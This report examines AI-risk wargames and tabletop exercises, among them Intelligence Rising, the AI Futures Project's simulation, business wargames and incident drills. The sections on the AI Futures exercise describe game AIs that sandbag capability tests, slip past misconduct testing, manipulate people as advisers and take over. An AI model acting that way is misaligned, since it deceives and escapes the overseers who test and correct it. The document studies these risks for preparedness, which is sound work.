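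FlowGPT looks closer to current events. People using AI agents, rather than agents acting on their own, carried out the AI-enabled attacks of autumn 2026. The premise that a capable model could help ordinary criminals also has experimental support. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* tested publicly available AI models on practice hacking challenges, using prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Some of the challenges had been too hard for fairly skilled people using 2025 chatbots. A practice challenge is easier to hack than a defended hospital network, but the results suggest that the FlowGPT exercise didn't exaggerate how little expertise an attacker would need.

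The real cases also show that an AI company can make the attribution, a possibility that Robot Insurgency left out of turn 1. Anthropic attributed an AI-run hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025, and OpenAI identified its own models in July 2026. A company can examine how people use a model on its servers and may recognise an attack before government investigators do. It can't do this once an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, which is the situation the European officials faced in turn 2.

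## Playing out a race to advanced AI over several years

A Day After exercise may cover only a week or so, but a race to build advanced AI could last for years. What a government can do in the fifth year depends on what companies built in the first. A game about such a race needs rules for how the technology advances, and designers have set them in two nearly opposite ways. In Intelligence Rising, players choose what to research and dice rolls determine whether it works. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, the organisers fix the pace of progress beforehand and the players have to cope with it.

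### How Intelligence Rising works

The game grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which "did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, developed the idea with colleagues. For about two years they ran it without fixed rules, letting players take any action they could think of while the facilitator decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was to be something the player thought only 10% likely. A game with 40 actions would then contain about four surprises, enough to push the story away from what any expert would have predicted.

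The scenarios varied so much that the designers found it hard to see patterns in them, so from 2019 they gave the game a fixed structure with four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually Alphabet (or Microsoft) and Tencent (or Baidu). Most games have 8 to 12 players. Each turn represents two years, and a session of about four hours covers ten to fourteen years.

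In every turn, the teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as passing a law, hacking a rival, or blockading an island. Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the game's introductory slides for players, at least one of the two must be public. With only two actions, teams can't attend to every issue. A president who uses one on an election and the other on a trade dispute has none left for AI.

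Teams also divide their "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power, among research projects. The projects lie on a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries depend on which. For instance, a team must research a general language model before it can sell a product that continues a user's text or build a system for automated propaganda. The model attracts talent, the product brings in money, and the propaganda system increases the team's influence. An early version of the tree had many branches, but the online version of the game, which its designers began testing in April 2020, has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and one for systems that learn by acting in complex environments.

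Level four, the top of the tree, contains two technologies that would transform society. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that together could do as much as AGI without being a single agent.

The organisers keep a score for each team's military ("hard") power, influence ("soft" power), cyber power and budget. They also track global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. New AI products can create "concerns", such as mass unemployment, which lower stability unless somebody spends an action on them. A team wins if one of its four scores stays at least 3 points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely builds one of the two transformative technologies. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if a team deploys a transformative technology that turns out to be unsafe.

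### A sample turn

In the second turn of an imagined game, covering 2029 and 2030, stability stands at 6 and Alphabet has six units of talent. During negotiations, Alphabet agrees to let American inspectors test its next model in return for more visas for researchers. China proposes that everyone publish their safety research. The teams then write down their moves.

The United States passes its testing law in public and uses its other action on the coming election. China publishes its safety research and secretly uses four points of cyber power to try to steal Alphabet's. Tencent launches a product that writes persuasive text. Alphabet publicly opens a laboratory in Africa and secretly recruits engineers from Tencent. Alphabet also puts four units of talent into a more capable language model and two into a safety technique.

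The facilitator now resolves all the moves at once. A research project gets one six-sided die for each unit of talent, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. If one success is enough, the chance that a project with *n* dice succeeds is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. Alphabet has an 80% chance of getting its model and a 56% chance of getting its safety technique. Suppose it gets only the model.

The hackers also roll four dice, so they have the same 80% chance. If Alphabet had used its secret action to protect its networks, the facilitator might have asked for two successes, and China's chance would have fallen to 41%. In this turn the theft succeeds, and the facilitator tells only the Chinese team, so the American team starts the third turn without knowing that China already has the model its testing law was meant to cover. Stability drops to 5 because nobody dealt with the concern raised by Tencent's product.

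The odds also affect how much progress a company gives up to work on safety. If Alphabet had put all six units into the model, its chance of getting it would have risen only from 80% to 91%. With three units on each project, both chances would have been 70%. Each extra die adds less than the last, so under these assumptions a company can do a good deal of safety research without falling far behind. If companies in the game still neglect it, the players' fear of losing is a more likely cause than the progress they would give up.

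Much still depends on the facilitator's judgement, because no table covers whether a testing law works or how Congress would react if the president tried to nationalise Microsoft. For the nationalisation, the facilitator might make the American team pass one check for opposition in Congress and another for the company's legal challenge.

### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. After each game, the facilitator was asked to fill in a form with the main events and the prominence of eleven themes, but the team has forms for only 17 games. Facilitators had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games. A fourth author, who had run none of the games, gave each of the three facilitators their own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed what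 policymakers need to know, what kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. Together they sorted these points into clusters on virtual sticky notes.

The results are therefore patterns that three people remember, and most are reported without a count. A reader can't tell whether a pattern described as common occurred in 15 games or 35.

Research theft was among the most frequent events. Governments and companies hacked one another from the early turns, and cyber power often decided the result late in the game. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research while another led in cyber power, so the research leaders had their work stolen just before they could benefit from it. They discovered only in the last turn that they had never secured it. The facilitators also noticed that a military build-up could be less destabilising than a cyber one, perhaps because hacking forces, unlike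 armies, can grow in secret.

The four teams usually became two blocs. The Chinese government and its company often sat at one table and planned their moves together without being told to. The US government had to persuade its companies, which deceived it much more often than the Chinese companies deceived theirs. Later in the game, China tended to nationalise its company, while the United States settled for a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on deployment.

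The facilitators describe the Chinese side as more predictable than the American one and often more careful about safety. This contrast comes partly from the rules. Every four simulated years, the American team faces an election that depends partly on dice, and nationalisation is harder for it than for China. The players' backgrounds also matter. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, 7 in the United States, 8 entirely online and none in China, so the games show how mostly European and American players imagine the Chinese government would behave. Even when playing their own country's government, American players found it hard to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

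Governments reacted slowly. While companies were automating large parts of the economy, some government players were still working on misinformation and data protection. Stability typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. This was partly because the designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Players could have avoided this outcome but seldom did. Some governments took strong action on safety at the start, but then dropped the subject to pursue other goals.

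Rival states often did not begin to negotiate until one of them was about to deploy a transformative system, and under that pressure they usually failed to reach terms both could accept. In a few games, they agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if more work had gone into verification. At least one party usually cheated, typically one with a lot of research capacity. The facilitators saw the best results when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and attached strict verification to a treaty.

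When one side was clearly ahead, the runner-up sometimes attacked to stop it. For example, China and Tencent might try to cripple Alphabet's research in the last turn. The facilitators came to think a state would feel justified in attacking if it expected to lose its independence once its rival had the technology. They now consider a guarantee of both sides' autonomy essential to a good outcome. A victory rule that rewards domination probably encourages this fear in players, but real governments could have it without one. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan to gain control of chip production, which slowed American companies but did not stop them.

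### Several winners, and nobody who waits

More than one team often built transformative AI on the final turn of these games, although players tend to expect a race to have one winner. Each of those teams had to roll separately for safety, and if any system was unsafe, the story ended badly. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe and the systems fail independently, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one system, 64% with two and 51% with three. If all three teams used the same safety methods, their systems would tend to be safe or unsafe together, and the chance of a good ending would be closer to 80%. Even a selfish leading team therefore has a reason to share its safety research with its rivals.

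At the end of almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a transformative system the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players worried about AI risk in their own lives. In 25 of the 43 games, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is widespread.

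Such players were acting as company bosses, whom they may imagine as reckless, so they may not have shown the unusual caution one might expect of them. The end of the session also matters, because a team that waits in the last turn of a four-hour game may never get another turn, while losing a gamble has no real consequences. An organiser could test this by telling players that the game will continue for an unknown number of turns. If teams still refused to wait, the end of the session would be a weaker explanation.

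When players paused development before reaching the top level, they gained time to check whether their systems were safe. The facilitators say that this often prevented a catastrophe, but that such caution may be less realistic. Together, the two observations suggest that a pause is easier to agree on while nobody is within one move of winning.

### The agreement that came apart

Players' published accounts of an early online game show how an agreement can fail. Over six simulated years, the American team led negotiations on a treaty to stop most research into more capable AI and share safety research. All four teams eventually supported it, but other companies, which the facilitator controlled, had not signed and kept advancing.

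The Chinese player had played before and used the talks as cover. From the first round, China put secret actions into cyber power, where it already led the United States by 5 points to 4. At a hurried moment, the player copied out a new draft of the treaty and omitted a line that would have banned hacking and lowered China's cyber power by a point. The American team signed it without noticing.

China then came close to the 3-point lead that would win the game. To prevent this, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet breaking the treaty to research cyber weapons. Alphabet instead researched human-level decision-making, one step from AGI, and did so openly because its player hadn't understood how secret moves worked. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. China survived, spent years checking its own system and deployed it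 safely. This is nearly an exception to the pattern that nobody waits, but by then China had no serious rival left.

Two features of the game contributed to this disaster. Under the victory rule, the American team had to break its own treaty or lose. One of its players later wrote that another team's victory was better than everyone's defeat, and that it had been a mistake not to act on this sooner. The player had also been reluctant to do so in what was supposed to be a fun, competitive game. The crisis became public through a misunderstanding of the rules, so it provides little evidence about how a company would hide such a project.

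The account is more useful on timing. The American player had already used both actions for the turn when Alphabet announced its research, and had about two minutes to think of a response. A real government would have longer, but its attention could just as easily be committed elsewhere. The missing line also shows why anyone negotiating a treaty on AI should compare the final text with the previous draft before signing.

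### What the study can support

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and many of the outcomes depended on their assumptions. They regularly shared lessons with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruited most of their players by word of mouth.

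Having only four teams is another limitation. In early games, teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it had little effect on the outcome, so the designers left them out. This also excluded start-ups, which the facilitators introduced only as outside shocks, even though start-ups were making many of the most innovative AI systems by the time of the study.

In 2023 the designers also introduced a "policy tree", based on research into governing advanced AI. The study excludes every game that used it, though including them might have changed its findings on government. Those games could show whether government players are slow because they lack ideas or because they have only two actions a turn. If they were just as slow with a list of policies to choose from, better briefings for ministers would be unlikely to solve the problem.

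The technology tree assumed faster progress than its designers' median forecasts, partly to make players take rapid progress seriously and partly to keep the geopolitics familiar. To the designers' dismay, actual progress by 2024 was closer to the tree than to their forecasts. They hadn't intended the tree as a forecast, so the match is weak evidence of their forecasting skill, but it supports building a game around a faster pace than the organisers think likely.

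The facilitators believe that playing changes players' minds. They saw players' concerns shift from data privacy and biased algorithms to catastrophic risks, and many players came away less sure that good intentions lead to good outcomes. CSER uses surveys before and after play to measure such changes, and the study refers to a forthcoming separate evaluation based on surveys and interviews. That evaluation does not seem to have appeared, so the evidence is still what facilitators noticed in conversation during and just after the games. Players may well say that they are more worried just after a game that ends in catastrophe. It is unknown whether they still think so six months later, or do anything differently at work.

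### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project based its exercise on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up the development of their successors, leading to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The scenario then splits into two endings, one disastrous for humanity and one not, depending on what the American and Chinese governments and other powerful groups decide. The exercise lets people look for other endings.

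Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described a session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in June 2025. There were about a dozen players, including one as the US president, one as the president's chief of staff, and one representing everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. AI abilities grew at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, and a facilitator from that project guided the session as players pursued their characters' goals.

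Adler played the AI. Dice determined the AI's values before the game, because the designers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably behave as its developers want. The roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of the good of humanity but wasn't evil. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human values, one that doesn't, or a mixture.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
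|---|---|---|
| Time covered by a 30-minute round | Two years | A few months |
| Pace of AI progress | Depends on players' research and on dice | Follows *AI 2027* |
| Who plays the AI | Nobody | One participant |
| What decides whether the AI is safe | A dice roll when a team deploys it | A random draw of its starting values |

The difference in the last row greatly affects what players practise. In Intelligence Rising, a team can pay for safety research and hope that its final roll goes well. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI already has its values when play begins, and the other players have to find out what they are. Because the values are drawn at random, players can't guess them from how such stories usually go or from what they know about the person playing the AI.

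Players can misjudge the AI in either direction. In one session the AI was on the humans' side, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever they tested its abilities, they found that it was deliberately underperforming, and they were horrified. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that they had wanted a smooth transition. In another session, all the AIs had bad values, but they refused to build smarter successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. A designer who had scripted the AI as a power-seeking villain would have missed both possibilities.

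A preset pace saves time and spares the organisers from inventing a research system, but it prevents players from learning what makes progress faster or slower. If the president spends a turn doubling the budget for computing power, the calendar may not change at all. The organisers do let players interrupt the calendar, and one version of the exercise centres on a pause.

### A pause led by Washington and a pause sought by Beijing

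A participant in two runs of the game compared them publicly. In the first, the US government was far more competent and far more worried about losing control of AI than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, much like the one in the AI Futures Project's own scenario for the US government, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, which considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected the real actors to, and the AIs won easily.

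The participant attributes this to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks fail, it can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control to the AI. China therefore gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't fear an AI takeover. In the second run, China could not even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

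Time was also short because the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). One of the exercise's designers thought China could have done better by pushing aggressively for a deal from the start, and wanted to try again.

Other events in the second run could have contributed to the result. The AI sought power but had ethical limits. American companies tested it mainly for flagrant misconduct, which it would never have committed, so it passed. Later, everyone important had to rely on AI advisers, which used every quarrel between people to advance their own goals. People under the advisers' influence then rewrote the rules the AI was supposed to follow.

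Missiles also destroyed many data centres, which made control of Taiwan more important, an effect that a planner might not foresee. If the world's stock of AI chips equals 40 months of Taiwan's production, one month's output adds 2.5% to the stock. If missiles then destroy three-quarters of the stock, the same output adds 10%, and control of Taiwan matters four times as much.

The two runs illustrate the bargaining argument but barely test it. They differed in which government wanted a pause, but the AI's goals were drawn at random and the players made many other choices. If the identity of the government made no difference and humans won half of all runs, a human win in the first run and an AI win in the second would still occur one time in four. The argument is plausible because it rests on facts outside the game, such as the American lead in computing power. A better test would use the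 same AI goals each time, repeat each version with several groups, and start some games early enough for China to catch up.

In the online game of Intelligence Rising, as in the AI Futures Project's optimistic run, the United States led an agreement to stop, but it then let the agreement fail. In the optimistic run, the organisers had stipulated a US government that was determined to make the pause work. That run therefore suggests what such a government might achieve, but it can't show that a government would stay determined while a rival was catching up.

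### Playing something cleverer than the player

As Adler points out, the person who plays a superintelligence is not superintelligent. Their plans for taking over the world are probably worse than those of a system far more intelligent than any human. Similarly, an amateur asked to play the part of a chess grandmaster can't find the grandmaster's moves, but can be fairly sure that the grandmaster would win.

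Intelligence Rising relies on this second kind of knowledge. Nobody plays the AI, and the game stops when somebody would have to. A dice roll then replaces everything the AI would do. This avoids bad imitations of a superior mind, but it also leaves out the events a government would most want to rehearse, such as the weeks in which officials begin to suspect that their AI adviser is working against them.

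The AI Futures Project accepts that the person playing the AI will do so imperfectly, and it simplifies the role. Dice rolls determine the AI's goals and the scenario sets its capabilities, so the player doesn't have to invent its values or demonstrate that it could do a researcher's work. In early rounds, its abilities are still close to human. One AI's goals included obeying its developer's published rules, so the player used OpenAI's actual specification for its models as a reference. The player also treated copies of an AI with different instructions as separate factions, which came into conflict. The game's world had thousands of AI groups, too many to play, but the five largest controlled about 90% of the computing power, so playing a few was enough.

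None of this shows what a superintelligence would plan, and neither does giving the AI's role to a language model that isn't superintelligent. If a human player finds a way for the AI to take control, a cleverer system with the same abilities could presumably find it too. But if the humans win, it may only be because the AI was played poorly. A sponsor should therefore give much more weight to an easy defeat for the humans than to an easy victory.

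Even that inference is limited, because the organisers decide which abilities the AI has and when it gets them. The participant who compared the two runs doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. If persuasion was decisive, the humans could have avoided defeat had the organisers made the AI less persuasive. The human side is also weaker than it would be in reality, because one person stands in for a whole ministry and has half an hour to cover several months. Before drawing conclusions from an AI victory, an organiser should identify the ability that made it possible and replay the session without it from the point where it came into play.

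### How much depends on 2027

The exercise takes its timeline from the forecast *AI 2027*, so a sponsor may ask whether the forecasters still believe it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from early 2026, says that the original year "remains a top possibility" and that much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. The scenario came out before AI solved several famous mathematical problems years ahead of most forecasts, so it may no longer reflect the forecasters' views.

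The speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from helping researchers to far surpassing them, matters more to the exercise than the year in which it is set. AI Futures Project still considered a fast takeoff highly plausible. An organiser can move a nine-month crisis from 2027 to 2030 by changing the date and the names of the leaders. If the same progress took three years, an afternoon would be too short to play it in rounds of a few months, and the players' options would change. China would have time to build more chips, the United States would hold an election, and a treaty could include inspections that take a year to set up. A government that can run two sessions would learn more by varying the speed than by varying the year.

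## Testing the plans of a company or other organisation

Few companies can influence how fast AI advances, but they all have to set prices, sign contracts and answer to customers as it advances. They can test their plans with two kinds of exercise. In a competitive business wargame, teams play the company and its rivals, and another team plays the market and judges their offers. In an incident exercise, staff respond to a failure or an attack in roles close to their own jobs.

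A business wargame suits decisions that competitors will react to, such as a price, an investment or a merger. An incident exercise suits decisions that staff must make quickly with poor information, such as whether to shut a system down, what to tell customers, and who has the authority to decide.

### Playing against competitors

A firm that sells accounting software to 100,000 small businesses for $50 a month might use a wargame to test a price cut to $40. A few of its managers would play the firm, while other teams would play its closest rival and a start-up whose AI agent does the bookkeeping by itself. The rival teams would prepare from public sources, such as the competitors' accounts, price lists, job adverts and statements to investors. Salespeople who have lost customers to the closest rival would be good people to play it.

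In each round, which might represent six months, the teams write down their offers without seeing the others'. The control team removes the names and passes the offers to the market team, whose members play particular customers, such as a café owner or a builder with ten employees. They choose what to buy and explain why. The control team then works out each company's revenue and announces the results.

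Suppose the market team's choices imply that the firm would have 140,000 customers if it alone cut its price, but would stay at 100,000 if the rival matched the cut. Monthly revenue, now $5 million, would rise to $5.6 million if the rival kept its price and fall to $4 million if it matched. If *q* is the probability that the rival matches, and extra customers cost nothing to serve, the cut raises expected revenue only when 5.6(1 − *q*) + 4*q* > 5, or when *q* is below 37.5%.

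A manager could do that sum without a game, but the team playing the rival might do something the sum leaves out, such as giving the software away and charging for tax advice. The firm would then have to ask whether anyone will still pay for accounting software in two years, which matters more than the $10.

The same game can test an investment. The firm could buy three years' use of an AI model for $1 million a year, or pay as it goes, starting at $1.2 million a year. If prices stay the same, the contract saves $600,000 over the three years. If prices halve every year, the contract costs $900,000 more than paying as it goes, which would total $2.1 million. The start-up, which has no contract, could then also use its falling costs to undercut the firm, and the people playing the start-up have a strong incentive to spot this.

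The market team is the weakest part of the game, because the employees who play it know far more about the products than a café owner does and may want their own firm to win. Their choices are a poor forecast of sales, but the firm can check their reasons with real customers afterwards. Real competitors should not take part, because discussing future prices with them risks breaking competition law.

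Managers may also reject the result of a game, as the executives of Contact Energy did. A surprising result is harder to dismiss if it recurs over several replays, as FMC's did about its merger, than if it comes from a single game.

### Card games and official exercises for AI incidents

The cheapest way to start rehearsing incidents is HAIWIRE, an open card game from IQT Labs, which is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Under the *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, players draw a card describing a real AI incident and discuss their response for about two minutes. On one card, a lender's algorithm offers men ten times as much credit as women. Green cards come with two injects (new developments in the scenario), yellow cards with three, and red cards, which mark incidents involving injury or a risk of death, with four.

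The players discuss each inject for another two minutes, then roll a ten-sided die. If they roll a 1 to 7, their response fails and the problem persists. An 8 or 9 removes that inject, and a 10 resolves the whole incident. One incident takes 12 to 15 minutes. In a group of five or more, one player can act as the "Conscience of the Community", who judges how well the others prevented and repaired harm to people.

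The result of the die roll does not depend on what the players decided. With *n* injects, the chance of either rolling a 10 or removing every inject is 1 − 0.9ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ. This is 23% for a green card, 28% for a yellow one and 35% for a red one, so the most serious incidents are the easiest to resolve. This hardly matters if the aim is to practise carrying on after a plan fails. A firm that wants to know whether its plan is good should drop the die, which the extended rules make optional, and have a facilitator rule on each response.

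IQT also designed a longer exercise with the law firm Luminos.Law. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 90-minute session at the US National Defense University in September 2023. Seven players took roles on an intelligence agency's incident team, including data scientist, senior analyst, lawyer and deputy director. The agency had used an AI tool to judge whether an important video was fake, and someone alleged that the tool was unreliable. The allegation had a basis in IQT's 2021 tests of similar tools, in which one tool was six times more likely to call a genuine video fake if it showed an East Asian face than if it showed a white one.

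The officer playing the senior analyst tried to keep the agency's stated confidence in the video low and to ensure that any mistake would be blamed on the tool rather than the analysts. This led to a conflict with the data scientist. The players then received an inject saying that China was about to invade Taiwan, which left little time for people to check the video themselves. The group passed the intelligence on, but it turned out to be wrong, and the president's senior adviser sharply rebuked them.

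The officer playing the deputy director had tried to postpone the question of blame until the team had found a way forward. A firm and its AI supplier could easily have the same quarrel, and they might also argue over their contract. This account comes from two players' memories of one session, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. One of the players also thought the group decided slowly because its members hardly knew one another, which is a good reason for a firm to run the exercise with the team that would respond in a real crisis.

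The US government held its first AI incident exercise with private companies in June 2024. CISA brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Virginia for a four-hour simulation of an attack on an AI-enabled system. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, and participants said such an attack would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA later held another exercise and planned to use the lessons of both in a playbook for government and industry.

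In *Thoughts*, a commentary on the CISA exercise, Lucas praises how the agency ran it but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to work on, because it involves so many kinds of information and so many pairs of organisations. A firm can apply this advice by asking narrower questions. People can easily say yes to "Would our supplier keep us informed?", but will find it harder to say whether the supplier could produce a list of last week's refused claims within two hours, and whom to ring for it.

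### A half-day exercise for a firm that depends on an outside model

In a hypothetical example, a home insurer uses another company's AI model to settle claims. The model handles 2,000 claims a day, approving 1,600 and refusing 400. Without it, the staff can handle 500 a day.

Seven players take roles close to their real jobs. The deputy chief executive chairs, and the others are the heads of claims, technology, security, legal affairs and communications, and the manager of the supplier contract. An eighth player speaks for the customers, an idea borrowed from HAIWIRE's Conscience. The facilitator plays the supplier, the regulator and anyone else the team calls, while a notetaker keeps a timed log. The chief executive stays away until the closing discussion, because the players might otherwise wait for the boss to decide.

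The exercise takes four hours: 30 minutes for the briefing, 45 minutes for each of three injects, a 15-minute break and an hour for discussion. During the briefing, every player privately writes down who is allowed to switch the model off. If eight players write four different names, the firm has found a serious problem before play begins.

**A faulty model.** On Monday morning, a claims handler reports that the model has been refusing valid claims for storm damage, perhaps 60 a day. Leaving the model on would wrongly deny repairs to those 60 households a day, while switching it off would leave 1,500 claims a day unanswered. A good team may decide to let the model keep approving claims but send all 400 daily refusals to the staff, who have time for 500. The technology head then has to say whether the system allows this and how long the change would take.

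On Thursday, the supplier says that an intruder may have seen the insurer's customer files. The supplier needs five days to find out and asks the insurer to say nothing until then. A journalist who has heard about the intrusion will publish at six o'clock. The team has to choose between alarming customers over a leak that may not have happened and letting them read about it in the news. In the European Union, a firm generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, so the lawyer also has to decide whether the 72 hours have started.

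**A withdrawn model.** That evening, the supplier announces that it will withdraw the model at midnight and offers a replacement that the insurer has never tested. The chief executive is on a long flight, so the deputy must choose between using an untested model and letting claims pile up. The size of the existing backlog depends on Monday's decision. A team that switched the model off has 4,500 claims waiting after three days, or nine days' work for the staff. If the team only diverted the refusals, it has no backlog and has time to test the replacement for a day or two. The facilitator should prepare both versions.

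| Inject | What to record | Changes that might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | Minutes until someone decides, who it was, and which options nobody knew were possible | A duty manager with written authority to switch the model off; a tested way to send refusals to staff |
| Possible leak | Which facts the players asked for and who held them | Draft messages to customers; a contract that obliges the supplier to report intrusions and share its logs |
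| Withdrawn model | Who approved the replacement and what tests they required | A second model that the firm tests every quarter; a minimum notice period for withdrawal; written powers for the deputy |

For each decision, the log should also record what the players expected to happen next. Otherwise, by the closing discussion, they may wrongly believe that they foresaw the next inject.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends two documents that would contain most of these changes. The first is a short-term containment plan, written before an AI system goes into use, for what to do with the system while the firm finds out why it failed, which can take weeks. The second is an incident policy that sets out, among other things, who makes decisions, how to reproduce a reported fault, how to preserve the affected data, and when to watch an incident instead of stopping it.

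IQT analysed 169 incidents reported between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker, so the insurer's exercise opens with an ordinary fault. The figure covers only failures that reached the media and predates today's AI agents, so a firm would be unwise to leave attacks out.

Every change needs an owner and a deadline. Three months later, the organiser can repeat the Monday inject without warning while a different manager is on duty. If the staff still need forty minutes to find someone who is allowed to switch the model off, the new policy has made no difference in practice.

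### What AI companies and finance ministries rehearse

The insurer's supplier may be running its own exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports for the news site Axios that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. The executives expect a cyberattack that could cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. This is the report that Lawson criticised as fatalistic.

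The planners focus on the political aftermath and assume that Democrats, strengthened by the November elections, will move fast to shut down AI. The companies mainly educate members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Many researchers and executives in the industry think a major incident is inevitable, but a company can rehearse for one without believing that.

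These accounts leave out what a customer would most like to know, such as how quickly a company can cut off a dangerous model and who has the authority to order it. The companies may practise this too, but nobody has published the results. An exercise covering only the politics would mainly test the companies' lobbying. A large customer could ask its supplier to join an exercise like the insurer's, with the supplier's own incident staff taking the calls.

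The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 will hold joint exercises to test how the financial system copes with AI-driven cyberattacks, according to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026), which cites Reuters. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October 2026 after a meeting in Bangkok.

The official communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, is vaguer and refers only to a discussion of how the most advanced AI models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". By the next day officials had set no date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), though a G7 group of cyber experts had completed a simulation of a large cross-border attack in May.

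A joint exercise can reveal failures that no bank would find alone. For instance, five banks might all plan to switch to the same backup supplier of AI models, one that has spare capacity for only two. Each plan would work in that bank's own exercise, but in a shared crisis three of the banks would have no backup.

### When a movement's tactics met a race to AGI

Charities and campaigns can also test their strategies. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to test whether their strategies would still work amid rapid AI progress and international tension. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the game, which the organisation adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise. Over four rounds and three hours, participants played governments, AI labs, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media, in roles matched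 to their knowledge.

The scenario began in January 2029. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American labs had built AGI.

The movement's usual tactics mostly failed. Advocates ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa, but consumers kept buying the chicken because it was cheap and available. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture and won briefly, but once AGI could do their jobs, the US government ordered the company to fire them.

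In the first round, an American executive order had already banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. After lobbying by meat companies, some campaign groups lost their tax-exempt status, and major funders stopped supporting animal rights organisations. As war between the United States and China came closer, governments cared about the price and supply of food and hardly at all about animal welfare.

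Two developments did favour animals, though public pressure decided neither. China developed a cage-free version of Golden Wing after the EU used its regulations to keep the original out. Several governments also invested in alternative proteins to secure their food supply in case of war. This suggests that a campaign group could prepare import standards and food-security arguments before a crisis, while officials still have time to read them.

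Sentient Futures reports that every run of its game ended in conflict between the United States and China, but this is weaker evidence because the group had built the game from one about that rivalry. The organisers said afterwards that they would require more of the players' actions to concern animals. The game also barely tested the movement's plans, because the people playing the animal groups felt "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a strategy beforehand.

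A fairer test would have each group bring a written strategy and play it twice, once with the great powers close to war and once with a truce that holds. If mass campaigning also failed under the truce, the threat of war would not explain its failure.

Losing tax-exempt status is worth planning for even if the war never happens. A charity can ask its lawyers now how many months it could keep paying staff without that status, and which partner organisations abroad could take over its work.

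### How a firm could tell whether games help

Very little published evidence shows that business games improve an organisation's results. Most accounts come from people who designed, sold or played the games, and a company has little reason to publicise a game that misled it. Successful firms may also have more time and money for games, so comparing firms that play them with firms that don't would prove little. Green's experiments showed that role-playing can predict how a dispute will end, but a company benefits from a correct prediction only if somebody acts on it.

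Choosing at random who plays would give better evidence. A retailer with 32 regional offices could give 16 of them the half-day incident exercise and have the other 16 spend the same half-day discussing their written plans. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether the game helped more than any other half-day spent thinking about incidents. Three months later, all 32 would face a surprise drill with a new incident, and assessors who didn't know which offices had played would time the response.

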